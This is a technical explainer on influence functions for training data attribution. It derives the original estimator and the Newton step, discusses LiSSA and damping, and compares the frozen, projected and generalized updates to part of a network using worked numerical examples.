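# Variants of influence functions for training data attribution

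## What an influence function estimates and how it is computed

Training data attribution studies how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on its training examples. One of its main tools is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if some of those examples counted for more, for less, or not at all. Computing the estimate requires only the trained model and its data, without training a second model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters to find out whether a model's answer splices together passages from its training text or draws on something more general.

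The idea comes from robust statistics. In 1974, Frank Hampel described the influence curve, which measures how far an estimate moves when an infinitesimal amount of contamination enters the data at one point. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, trace the idea to Hampel's 1968 doctoral dissertation and credit Cook and Weisberg (1982) with the closed formula that machine learning researchers later adopted.

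We can measure what an example contributed by deleting it, training again and comparing the two models, but doing this for a whole training set requires one new model per example. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would take 55,000 retrainings in the split that early influence experiments used. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call the procedure infeasible at the scale of language models. Finding one example's exact effect on a multilayer network can also be NP-complete in the worst case, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Measuring the effects of sets of examples can take even more retraining, since $n$ examples have $2^n$ subsets and each subset of interest needs its own training run.

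### The original estimator

Three quantities enter the formula. The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ is a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on the example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$ is the vector of slopes of the loss on $z$, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss $L$ at $\hat\theta$. It measures how quickly the slopes of $L$ change as the parameters change, so its eigenvalues are large in directions where $L$ curves sharply and small in directions where it curves little.

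Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the classical formula into deep learning, and their version is the original estimator from which later variants depart. Their derivation starts by giving one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and asking where the minimum goes. At a minimum the slopes are zero, so the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ satisfy

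$$0=\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon).$$

Write $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ for the movement of the parameters. If it is small, a first-order Taylor expansion around $\hat\theta$ turns the condition into

$$0\approx\big[\nabla L(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big]+\big[H+\epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta.$$

The term $\nabla L(\hat\theta)$ vanishes because $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

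$$\Delta\approx-\big[H+\epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big]^{-1}\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang then keep only terms proportional to $\epsilon$, which removes the correction inside the bracket and leaves $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting one means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, which gives $\Delta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$.

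For a set $S$ of deleted examples the contributions simply add. With the removal gradient

$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

the original estimator of the parameter change is

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta\approx H^{-1}g.$$

Published formulas differ in sign. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving an example more weight, which puts a minus sign in front, and Grosse and colleagues likewise start from adding an example. From here on, the sign refers to removal, so taking examples out moves the parameters by about $+H^{-1}g$. The sign is positive because training on an example holds down its loss, and removing it moves the parameters in a direction that increases that loss.

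The inverse Hessian determines how far the parameters move when a training point is removed. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. The same removal gradient moves the parameters less along a steep direction, where movement would sharply raise the loss on the remaining examples, than along a flat one. When they dropped $H^{-1}$ and compared gradients directly on a classifier that separates the digits 1 and 7, every training image with the test image's label looked helpful and every image with the other label looked harmful, although many harmful images shared the test image's label.

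### A worked example and the Newton step

A small example shows how the estimator behaves. The data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss on a data point $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta=3$. The loss on each point has gradient $\theta-x$ and second derivative 1, so $H=1$.

Removing the 6 lowers the mean from 3 to 2, so the true change is $-1$. The gradient at the removed point is $3-6=-3$, and dividing by $n=4$ gives $g=-0.75$. Since $H=1$, the original estimator gives $-0.75$, which has the correct sign but is a quarter too small in magnitude.

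The shortfall comes from the correction that the derivation threw away. The three remaining points contribute less curvature than four did: with the same divisor $n=4$, the Hessian of the remaining data is $3/4$. Putting that value in place of $H$ gives $-0.75/0.75=-1$, which is exact. This second formula,

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta\approx H_{-S}^{-1}g,\qquad H_{-S}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\notin S}\nabla^2\ell(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

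is the Newton step. Its name refers to Newton's method of minimization: it is one step of that method on the loss of the remaining data, starting from the old parameters. (Koh and Liang use the same phrase loosely for the original estimator, which takes its curvature from the full data.) The table gives both estimates for each of the four possible removals.

| Point removed | Its gradient at $\theta=3$ | Original estimator | Newton step | True change |
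|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −3 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The Newton step is exact when the loss is a quadratic function of the parameters, as in ordinary least-squares regression (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*). For other losses it is an approximation, because the curvature changes between the original minimum and the new one.

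The original estimator is still used because it takes little computation. The same inverse of $H$ works for every removal, and the estimate for a set is the sum of the estimates for its members. The Newton step needs a new inverse for each set and is not additive. The original estimator becomes less accurate as the removed data's share of the curvature grows. In the example of the mean, removing $k$ of $n$ points makes its estimate too small by the fraction $k/n$, which is negligible for one point in a million but serious for a whole class (later corrections for group removal address this). In models with about as many parameters as examples, or more, even a single example can supply a noticeable share of the curvature in some direction. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compared predictions with refits of logistic regression on image, text and audio data, and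 found that the original estimator typically understated the effect while the Newton step tracked it closely.

### From a parameter change to an attribution score

A list of millions of small parameter changes explains little by itself. People usually want to know what happens to something they can measure, such as the loss on a test example or the log-probability of a sentence that a language model wrote. Call that quantity $f(\theta)$. By the chain rule, removal changes it by about

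$$f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}g.$$

When $S$ contains one example, this number is that example's attribution score for the query. If $f$ is a test loss, a positive score means the loss would rise without the example, so the example helped.

In the example of the mean, a test point at 5 has loss $\tfrac12(3-5)^2=2$ and gradient $-2$ at $\theta=3$. The score for removing the 6 is $(-2)(-0.75)=1.5$. Retraining moves the mean to 2 and raises the test loss to 4.5, an increase of 2.5. Even the Newton step, which finds the new mean exactly, gives only 2, because the score uses a linear approximation of the quadratic test loss. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proves that, for quadratic losses and a single removed example, the Newton-step estimate of a loss change is exact except for the error from this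 linear approximation. An attribution score therefore contains two approximations, one in the parameters and one in the measured quantity.

### Ranking examples and editing a model

The table above also shows why the same formula can rank training points correctly but fail to predict the result of retraining. Each original estimate is exactly three quarters of the true change, so sorting the four points by their estimated effect on the mean gives the correct order. However, adding the estimate to the model gives 2.25, while retraining gives 2.

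Influence scores are more often used to rank training examples. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had deliberately removed children from the training data until only four remained, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The problem was not apparent from the learned coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marks a child. It was apparent from the influence scores for one of the misclassified children. Each of the four training children scored 30 to 40 times as high in magnitude as the next most influential patient, a ratio that would be the same if every score were off by the same factor.

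Editing a model requires a more accurate estimate than attribution does. An editor computes $H^{-1}g$ for the data to be forgotten, adds it to $\hat\theta$ and uses the result in place of a retrained model, so the length and direction of the step both matter, in every parameter. A ranking test is not enough to check the step, because it cannot detect an error that rescales all the scores. Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, observe that influence functions have been used more for attribution than for direct editing because their estimates of the model change are often unreliable. They therefore base their own updates on the curvature of the edited data, as the Newton step does, and change only part of the network.

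### Computing the estimate without the matrix

The Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries, or about $5\times10^{19}$ for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Practical methods therefore never form the full matrix. They compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product, $H^{-1}v$ for a given vector $v$, from quantities that take less computation to obtain.

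The Hessian-vector product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction $v$, so software can compute it by differentiating the gradient along that direction. For one training example, this takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient. One way to recover $H^{-1}v$ from products of the form $Hu$ is to minimize the quadratic function $\tfrac12u^{\top}Hu-v^{\top}u$, which has its minimum at $u=H^{-1}v$. The conjugate gradient method, a classical algorithm for such problems, finds this minimum exactly in at most $p$ steps and usually comes close in far fewer, but every step passes through the entire training set.

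The order of operations saves as much computation as the choice of solver. To rank training examples for one query, Koh and Liang apply $H^{-1}$ once, to the query's gradient $\nabla f$, and then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. This avoids applying $H^{-1}$ to every training gradient, which would take a million solves for a million examples. Grosse and colleagues count this ordering among the main computational advantages over retraining. An edit also needs only one solve, with $g$ as the vector.

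For large datasets Koh and Liang turned to LiSSA, the "Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm". Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had designed it as a fast way to train convex models. It rests on the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series: $H^{-1}=I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\dots$ whenever the powers of $I-H$ die out. In recursive form, with $r_0=v$,

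$$r_j=v+(I-H)\,r_{j-1},$$

and $r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}v$. At each step the algorithm replaces $H$ with the Hessian of one random example or a small batch, so a step costs no more than a few gradients. Koh and Liang run the recursion several times and average the results to reduce the noise.

Whether the recursion converges depends on the eigenvalues of $H$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\mu$. The error shrinks only if $0<\mu<2$. With $\mu=3$ and a starting value of 1, the iterates run 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on, away from the answer of one third. A negative eigenvalue also makes them grow without limit. Implementations therefore add two constants, a scale $\alpha$ and a damping term $\lambda$:

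$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(H+\lambda I)\big)r_{j-1}.$$

The limit is now $\alpha^{-1}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, so we multiply the result by $\alpha$ to get $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. The iteration converges only if $0<\alpha(\mu+\lambda)<2$ for every eigenvalue $\mu$ of $H$. So $\lambda$ must be large enough to make $\mu+\lambda$ positive for the most negative eigenvalue, and $\alpha$ must be small enough to keep $\alpha(\mu+\lambda)$ below 2 for the largest.

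Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, measured what these conditions require for real networks. They used the Gauss-Newton matrix, a substitute for the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues, and recommended the stricter step size $\alpha=1/(\mu_{\max}+\lambda)$. The largest eigenvalue was about 270 for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and about 5,600 for the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral. With $\lambda=5$, they recommended roughly 150 steps for ResNet-18 and 2,000 for Mistral. They also showed that the batch must be large enough, contrary to a common belief that any size works. A small $\alpha$ guarantees convergence only on average over the random batches. For a single run to converge, the batch must exceed a threshold that depends on the ratio of the sum of the eigenvalues to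 the largest one. This threshold was only about 100 images for ResNet-18 and 200 tokens of text for Mistral, which suggests that much of LiSSA's reputation for instability comes from poorly chosen settings.

Damping also distorts the estimate. Along an eigenvector it replaces the factor $1/\mu$ with $1/(\mu+\lambda)$, which barely changes the movement in steep directions but shrinks it drastically in flat ones. In the example of the mean, $\lambda=0.25$ would change the estimate from $-0.75$ to $-0.6$, further from the true value of $-1$. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, interpret damping as a penalty that keeps the parameters close to their old values. They note that nobody has a clear criterion for choosing its strength, although too small a value can degrade the estimates badly. Lyu and colleagues argue that the distortion matters more for an edit than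 for attribution, since an edit needs the actual displacement. But damping can also reorder the examples in an attribution ranking, because it shrinks different directions by different factors.

### Assumptions and the first check against retraining

The derivation drops $\nabla L(\hat\theta)$, which assumes that training has converged to a minimum. It also inverts $H$, which assumes that this minimum is unique and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The Taylor expansion assumes that the loss has two derivatives and that the change in the weights is small. Sindlinger and colleagues write that neural networks usually violate these conditions, and researchers have separately studied what the formula estimates in that case.

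Incomplete training also matters more for editing a model than for ranking examples. Koh and Liang show that when the parameters are near a minimum but haven't reached it, a Newton step taken after reweighting an example is approximately the sum of the influence term and a term that continues the unfinished training. The second term is the same for every example, so it doesn't change the ranking, but an edited model that omits it will differ from a model that trains further.

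Koh and Liang also compared the estimator with actual retraining. Their first test used logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. They picked a test image that the model had misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest scores, and retrained the model with each one removed in turn. Predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely. LiSSA did nearly as well with ten runs of 5,000 steps, which is fewer steps in total than there were training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

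The second test used a convolutional network that did not meet the theory's assumptions. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. This result did much to make influence functions look usable on neural networks, but other conditions of the test were favorable. The network had only 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST. After each removal, Koh and Liang trained for 30,000 steps from the existing parameters rather than from scratch, which kept the comparison model near the parameters at which the formula's derivatives were computed.

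## Frozen, projected and generalized updates to part of a network

The original estimator moves every parameter of a model, and in a neural network much of that movement can lie along directions in which the loss hardly curves. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of the Hessian $H$, each of length 1, and $\mu_i$ their eigenvalues. The estimate is a sum of movements along these eigenvectors:

$$H^{-1}g=\sum_i\frac{u_i^{\top}g}{\mu_i}\,u_i.$$

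A removal gradient with a component of 1 along a direction of curvature 100 moves the parameters by 0.01, while a component of 0.01 along a direction of curvature 0.001 moves them by 10. The quadratic approximation behind the formula predicts that the second movement lowers the loss on the remaining data by 0.05. But the approximation describes the loss near the trained parameters, and the true loss may rise steeply long before they have moved by 10.

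Neural networks have many flat directions. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian cluster near zero. Ordinary regularization is often too weak to help. In their experiments with ResNet image classifiers, its strength was about 0.0001, while the most negative eigenvalue was about −5. Flat directions also magnify errors in the Hessian, which practical methods estimate from samples of the data. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) show that if the sampling noise is equal in all directions, the variance of the estimated movement along an eigenvector is proportional to $1/\mu_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ is the curvature along that eigenvector.

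One response is to update only a subset $J$ of the parameters and hold the rest fixed. Lyu and colleagues propose this for model editing, arguing that flat directions can produce large parameter changes with little connection to the edited data. Fixing some parameters can block a flat direction because moving along it usually requires changing several parameters at once. Suppose the loss depends strongly on the sum of two weights and hardly at all on their difference. The flat direction raises one weight while lowering the other. If one weight is fixed, any change in the other also changes the sum, so the loss curves steeply along that change. When $H$ is positive definite, the smallest curvature within $J$ is never below the smallest curvature over all parameters, but how far above it is depends on the choice of $J$.

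### Deriving the three updates

Call the fixed parameters $K$ and list the editable ones first, so that the Hessian and the removal gradient split into blocks:

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}H_{JJ}&H_{JK}\\H_{KJ}&H_{KK}\end{bmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{bmatrix}g_J\\g_K\end{bmatrix}.$$

The block $H_{KJ}$ measures how moving the editable parameters changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the fixed ones. The matrix $H_J$ contains all the columns of $H$ that belong to $J$, so it is $H_{JJ}$ stacked on top of $H_{KJ}$.

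Removing examples turns the training loss into an edited loss, the loss on the remaining data. At the trained parameters the full loss has no slope, so the edited loss has slope $-g$. Its quadratic approximation, up to a constant, is

$$q(\Delta)=-g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

and the gradient of this approximation is $H\Delta-g$. The derivations below are the same if the Newton step's curvature matrix takes the place of $H$.

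The frozen form treats the parameters in $K$ as constants. Setting $\Delta_K=0$ leaves $q=-g_J^{\top}\Delta_J+\tfrac12\Delta_J^{\top}H_{JJ}\Delta_J$, whose slope vanishes at

$$\Delta_J^{\text{frozen}}=H_{JJ}^{-1}g_J.$$

This is the original estimator applied to a smaller model that has only the parameters $J$. If $H_{JJ}$ is positive definite, the resulting update minimizes $q$ over all changes to those parameters. The formula does not use the coupling block or the gradient with respect to the fixed parameters.

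For the projected form, an editor computes the full update $H^{-1}g$ and keeps only the entries in $J$. Block elimination shows what those entries contain. The rows of $H\Delta=g$ that belong to $K$ give $\Delta_K=H_{KK}^{-1}(g_K-H_{KJ}\Delta_J)$, and substituting this into the rows for $J$ gives

$$\big(H_{JJ}-H_{JK}H_{KK}^{-1}H_{KJ}\big)\,\Delta_J^{\text{projected}}=g_J-H_{JK}H_{KK}^{-1}g_K.$$

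The bracket is the curvature of the loss in the editable parameters when the others are free to adjust. It is lower than $H_{JJ}$ wherever the two groups are coupled, because the other parameters can move to offset part of the rise in loss. The editor then discards that movement, so the parameters in $J$ take the values they would have in a full update while the others keep their original values.

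The generalized form (GIF) starts from a property of the retrained model, whose gradient on the remaining data is zero in every parameter, including those in $K$. After a change limited to $J$, the approximate gradient is $H_J\Delta_J-g$. Making it zero would mean satisfying one equation per parameter of the network with only the parameters in $J$ as unknowns, which is usually impossible. So Lyu and colleagues minimize the length of this vector, the gradient residual:

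$$\Delta_J^{\text{GIF}}=\arg\min_{\Delta_J}\|H_J\Delta_J-g\|^2=(H_J^{\top}H_J)^{-1}H_J^{\top}g=H_J^{+}g.$$

The matrix $H_J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the least-squares counterpart of an inverse for a matrix with more rows than columns. The middle formula holds when the columns of $H_J$ are linearly independent. Written out in blocks, the update solves

$$\big(H_{JJ}^2+H_{JK}H_{KJ}\big)\,\Delta_J^{\text{GIF}}=H_{JJ}g_J+H_{JK}g_K,$$

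so both the coupling and the gradient of the fixed parameters affect it.

The three forms also require different computations. To multiply a vector by $H_{JJ}$, software pads it with zeros outside $J$, computes one Hessian-vector product and keeps the entries in $J$. Multiplying by $H_J^{\top}H_J$ takes two Hessian-vector products, the second applied to the complete output of the first. p-LiSSA, the solver that Lyu and colleagues built for the generalized form, repeats this pair at every step. The projected form needs the inverse-Hessian-vector product for the whole network, so restricting the edit saves no computation, and every flat direction still affects the solution before the editor discards the entries outside $J$.

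### A two-parameter example

Take a model with two parameters, of which only the first may change, and let

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The frozen step is $1/2$. The full update is $H^{-1}g=(2/3,-1/3)$, so the projected step is $2/3$. The editable column of $H$ is $(2,1)$, so $H_J^{\top}H_J=5$ and $H_J^{\top}g=2$. The generalized step is therefore $2/5$. For a step of size $s$, the quadratic loss changes by $s^2-s$, and the remaining gradient is $(2s-1,\,s)$.

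| Update | Change to the first parameter | Change in quadratic loss | Gradient residual | Distance from the full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.500 | −0.250 | 0.500 | 0.373 |
| Projected | 0.667 | −0.222 | 0.745 | 0.333 |
| Generalized | 0.400 | −0.240 | 0.447 | 0.427 |
| Full, both parameters free | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0 | 0 |

Each restricted form has the best value in one column. The frozen step lowers the loss most, the generalized step leaves the smallest residual, and the projected step ends closest to the full update. This holds for any positive-definite $H$, because all three forms look for the restricted change nearest to the full update $\Delta^*=H^{-1}g$ and differ only in how they measure distance. They minimize

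$$(\Delta-\Delta^*)^{\top}M(\Delta-\Delta^*)$$

with $M=I$ for the projected form, $M=H$ for the frozen form and $M=H^2$ for the generalized form. An error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ therefore counts with weight 1, $\mu$ or $\mu^2$ respectively. The projected form tries to match the full update as closely in flat directions as in steep ones, while the generalized form nearly ignores the flat ones.

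That difference becomes large when the parameters are strongly coupled. Raising the off-diagonal entries of $H$ from 1 to 1.9 gives eigenvalues of 3.9 and 0.1. The full update becomes about $(5.13,-4.87)$, two large movements whose effects on the loss mostly cancel. The projected form keeps only the first movement, which raises the quadratic loss by about 21. The frozen step is still 0.5 and still lowers the loss by 0.25, while the generalized step shrinks to 0.26 and lowers it by 0.19. The projected update is so large because it uses the full inverse, which includes a flat direction that the restriction was supposed to block.

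The generalized form can also raise the loss. Suppose the matrix is the first one above and the removal gradient is $(0,1)$, so that it is nonzero only for the fixed parameter. The frozen form leaves the model unchanged, which is optimal for the quadratic loss. The generalized form moves the first parameter by 0.2. This reduces the residual from 1 to 0.894 but raises the quadratic loss by 0.04, because it moves the editable parameter away from its optimum to offset the fixed parameter's gradient. The projected step is −0.333, in the opposite direction, and raises the loss by 0.111.

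Another weakness of the residual is that it depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose the second parameter in the original example is expressed in units ten times as large, so that a change of one unit has ten times the effect. The model's predictions stay the same, but the editable column of $H$ becomes $(2,10)$ and the generalized step falls from 0.4 to 0.019. With units a tenth as large, it rises to 0.499. The frozen and projected steps do not change in either case. Lyu and colleagues prove that multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the generalized update unchanged, which is also true of the other two, but that result does not cover rescaling individual parameters. In a network, gradients in one layer may be much larger than in another, and the residual adds up their squares as if they were comparable.

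All three forms agree when $J$ contains every parameter, since each then reduces to $H^{-1}g$. They also agree when there is no coupling ($H_{KJ}=0$), because the block formula for the projected form and the least-squares formula then both reduce to $H_{JJ}^{-1}g_J$. Even with coupling, they agree for a particular removal if the full update does not change the parameters in $K$. For example, with the original matrix and $g=(2,1)$, the full update is $(1,0)$, and each restricted form gives a step of 1.

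### Earlier methods and the names

The labels "freezing" and "projecting" come from the comparisons of Lyu and colleagues, who attribute each to an earlier paper. They took freezing from *FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020), a set of techniques for finding influential training examples faster. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They froze its first nine layers to save computation, which left about 14.7 million trainable parameters. Because those layers stayed fixed during fine-tuning, they would have the same values if the model were fine-tuned again without some examples, so the frozen form omits nothing that retraining would change. An edit that freezes parameters that changed in training is a cruder approximation, since retraining would change them too.

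Researchers have also restricted influence calculations to one or a few layers of a fully trained network, usually the last. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* notes that the choice of layers must then also be tuned, and cites Feldman and Zhang (2020) for evidence that influence estimates from a single layer can differ from those of the full model.

It is misleading to attribute projection to *Scaling Up Influence Functions*. In that paper, Schioppa and colleagues use Arnoldi iteration to find the directions of largest curvature in absolute value, and discard the rest. Each direction they keep is an eigenvector that combines many parameters, so an update along it would generally change every weight in the network. The projected form of Lyu and colleagues instead selects individual weights and keeps whatever the full update assigned to them, including movement along flat directions.

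An exact spectral projection also has no coupling. The Hessian maps each eigenvector to a multiple of itself, so a movement within the span of a set of eigenvectors produces no gradient outside it. If eigenvectors span the editable subspace, the frozen, projected and generalized forms are identical. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* recommends this kind of restriction when the Hessian has no inverse. It proposes holding the directions with zero curvature fixed and applying the usual formula to the others, with Arnoldi iteration as the practical approximation.

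*Scaling Up Influence Functions* includes a baseline that selects individual parameters at random, but it replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and so compares plain gradients. The paper also warns against restricting the Hessian to an arbitrary subspace, because multiplying a vector in the subspace by $H$ can give a vector outside it. For a subspace made of selected parameters, the restricted matrix is $H_{JJ}$ and the part of the product outside the subspace is $H_{KJ}\Delta_J$. In the two-parameter example, $H$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(2,1)$, and the frozen form ignores the second entry. The warning therefore applies more to the frozen form than to the projected one.

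"Generalized influence function" has other meanings too. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, use it for a formula that lets all parameters change and adds a term for models whose training stopped before the gradient reached zero. *A Modified Late Arrival Penalised User Equilibrium Model* (2024), a study of traffic equilibrium, uses the term, also abbreviated GIF, for a set of possible responses to a change in the data. Wu and colleagues (2023) used the abbreviation for a method that removes data from models trained on graphs.

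### How the case for the generalized form changed

In a 2024 version of their paper, Lyu and colleagues argued that the frozen and projected updates point in the wrong direction, and called the error "mathematically inevitable". They illustrated this with a linear regression with five weights and a bias, fitted to 1,000 artificial data points, 200 of which they had amplified and flipped in sign. They then estimated the effect of removing those 200, allowing only the first two weights to change. The generalized update brought these weights close to the optimum, while the frozen and projected updates missed it. They attributed the frozen update's error to information lost when it deletes rows of the Hessian, and the projected update's error to its use of coefficients that suit a different space.

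The explanation does not fit the example. Squared error is quadratic in the weights, so both rejected forms are exact when they use the curvature of the remaining 800 points. The frozen step gives the best values for the two weights while the other parameters stay fixed, and the projected step gives the values they would have after a complete refit. When there is coupling, the generalized step usually gives neither. In the two-parameter example, the frozen, projected and generalized steps give 0.5, 0.667 and 0.4 respectively.

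A different choice of curvature matrix could account for the result. The 2024 derivation of the generalized form excludes the removed examples from the Hessian, as the Newton step does. But in the same version's class-removal experiments, the frozen baseline uses the original estimator's formula, which includes them. If the regression example made the same comparison, the frozen update would have had a curvature mismatch unrelated to freezing, which could be large when a fifth of the data is removed.

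The 2024 version also omits a minus sign from its formula for the update. Its derivation gives the examples an extra weight $\epsilon$, for which the least-squares solution is $-\epsilon H_J^{+}$ times the sum of their gradients. Removal corresponds to a negative $\epsilon$, so using the formula as stated would move the parameters in the wrong direction. The revised version of November 2026 has the correct sign.

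The revision also drops the claim that freezing is misdirected. Lyu and colleagues now write that the two forms "answer different linearized problems". They acknowledge that exactly minimizing the edited loss over $J$ gives the lowest loss of any update confined to those parameters, including the generalized update, and that the two forms agree when there is no coupling. Freezing is therefore the better choice for an editor who cares only about loss on the remaining data and trusts the quadratic approximation.

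One argument for the generalized form is that its objective covers the whole network. At the retrained model, the gradient of the edited loss is zero for every parameter. If that loss curves upwards strongly enough in the region, the size of the gradient sets an upper limit on the distance to the retrained model. Lyu and colleagues base their error bounds on this relation. However, a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller distance. In the table, the generalized step has the smallest residual of the three restricted steps but lies farthest from the full update.

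A better argument for the generalized form is that it gives less weight to noisier directions. Under the assumptions of *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, errors in the full update have variance proportional to $1/\mu^2$ along each eigenvector, and the generalized form weights those directions by $\mu^2$. This weighting would make it a sensible estimator when the Hessian is noisy and the true change lies mostly within $J$. The argument is much weaker if retraining would also substantially move the other parameters.

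Least squares also helps when $H$ has negative eigenvalues. The matrix $H_J^{\top}H_J$ never has any, so the residual has a well-defined minimum and p-LiSSA can run without the damping that biases other solvers. However, the resulting step can still raise the loss, because a zero gradient can mark a maximum or a saddle point as well as a minimum. With a single parameter of curvature −1 and a removal gradient of 1, the least-squares step is −1, which reaches the top of the quadratic curve and raises the loss by 0.5.

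The revision's concession applies to an exact minimizer, which a single frozen step only approximates in a neural network. The generalized step could therefore still produce a better edit in practice, and Lyu and colleagues now base their case on comparisons of the resulting edits. In their 2024 experiments, they rescaled each update to a standard length and applied it in small repeated steps until the edited model reached its best score, so the comparison depended on the updates' directions and not on the lengths that the theory predicts. With only one editable parameter, as in the example above, the three updates would have been identical after rescaling whenever their signs agreed.

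## Choosing which parameters may change

A restricted update depends heavily on the set $J$ of editable parameters. Trying every set is impossible because there are about $10^{140}$ ways to choose even 100 parameters out of 1,000. Lyu and colleagues therefore prove two theorems about what a good set should look like, then score groups of parameters by quantities that are easier to compute.

### How far the edit can be from retraining

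Theorem 1 limits how much a measured quantity $f$, such as the test loss, can differ between the retrained model and a model edited with the generalized form:

$$\big|f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\theta^{\text{GIF}})\big|\le\frac{C_f}{\mu_{\min}}\Big[\frac{C_H}{2}\,\|H_J^{+}g\|^2+\rho(J)\Big].$$

The Hessian $H_{-S}$ is computed on the remaining data, $H_J$ contains its editable columns, and $\mu_{\min}$ is its smallest eigenvalue. The constants $C_f$ and $C_H$ limit how fast $f$ and the Hessian, respectively, change as the parameters move, and $C_H$ is zero for a quadratic loss. The generalized update is $H_J^{+}g$. The last term, $\rho(J)=\|g-H_JH_J^{+}g\|$, is the length of the part of the removal gradient that no movement within $J$ can cancel.

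The proof bounds the gradient that remains after the edit, then divides the result by $\mu_{\min}$ to bound the distance to the retrained model. The linear theory predicts a remaining gradient of $\rho(J)$, and the change in curvature along the update adds at most $\tfrac{C_H}{2}$ times the update's squared length.

Adding parameters to $J$ never raises $\rho(J)$, which reaches zero when every parameter may move. But the update may then include long movements along flat directions, and the first term grows with the square of its length. A looser version of the bound replaces $\|H_J^{+}g\|$ with $\|g\|/\sigma_{\min}(H_J)$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. Dropping columns from a matrix never lowers that value, so in the looser version a smaller set always does at least as well on the first term. Restriction gives a lower bound than the full update when

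$$\frac{C_H}{2}\Big(\|H_{-S}^{-1}g\|^2-\|H_J^{+}g\|^2\Big)>\rho(J).$$

For a quadratic loss the left side is zero, so restriction cannot help.

The factor $1/\mu_{\min}$ does not depend on $J$, so one flat direction anywhere in the network inflates the bound even if the edit avoids it. In the earlier two-parameter example, off-diagonal entries of 1 give $\mu_{\min} = 1$, so the bound on the distance to the full update equals the residual of 0.447, and the actual distance is 0.427. Raising the off-diagonal entries to 1.9 lowers $\mu_{\min}$ to 0.1 and raises the bound to 6.888, and the actual distance is 6.885. The distance is this large because, under a quadratic loss, the retrained model moves far along the flat direction, while fixing the second parameter keeps the edit short.

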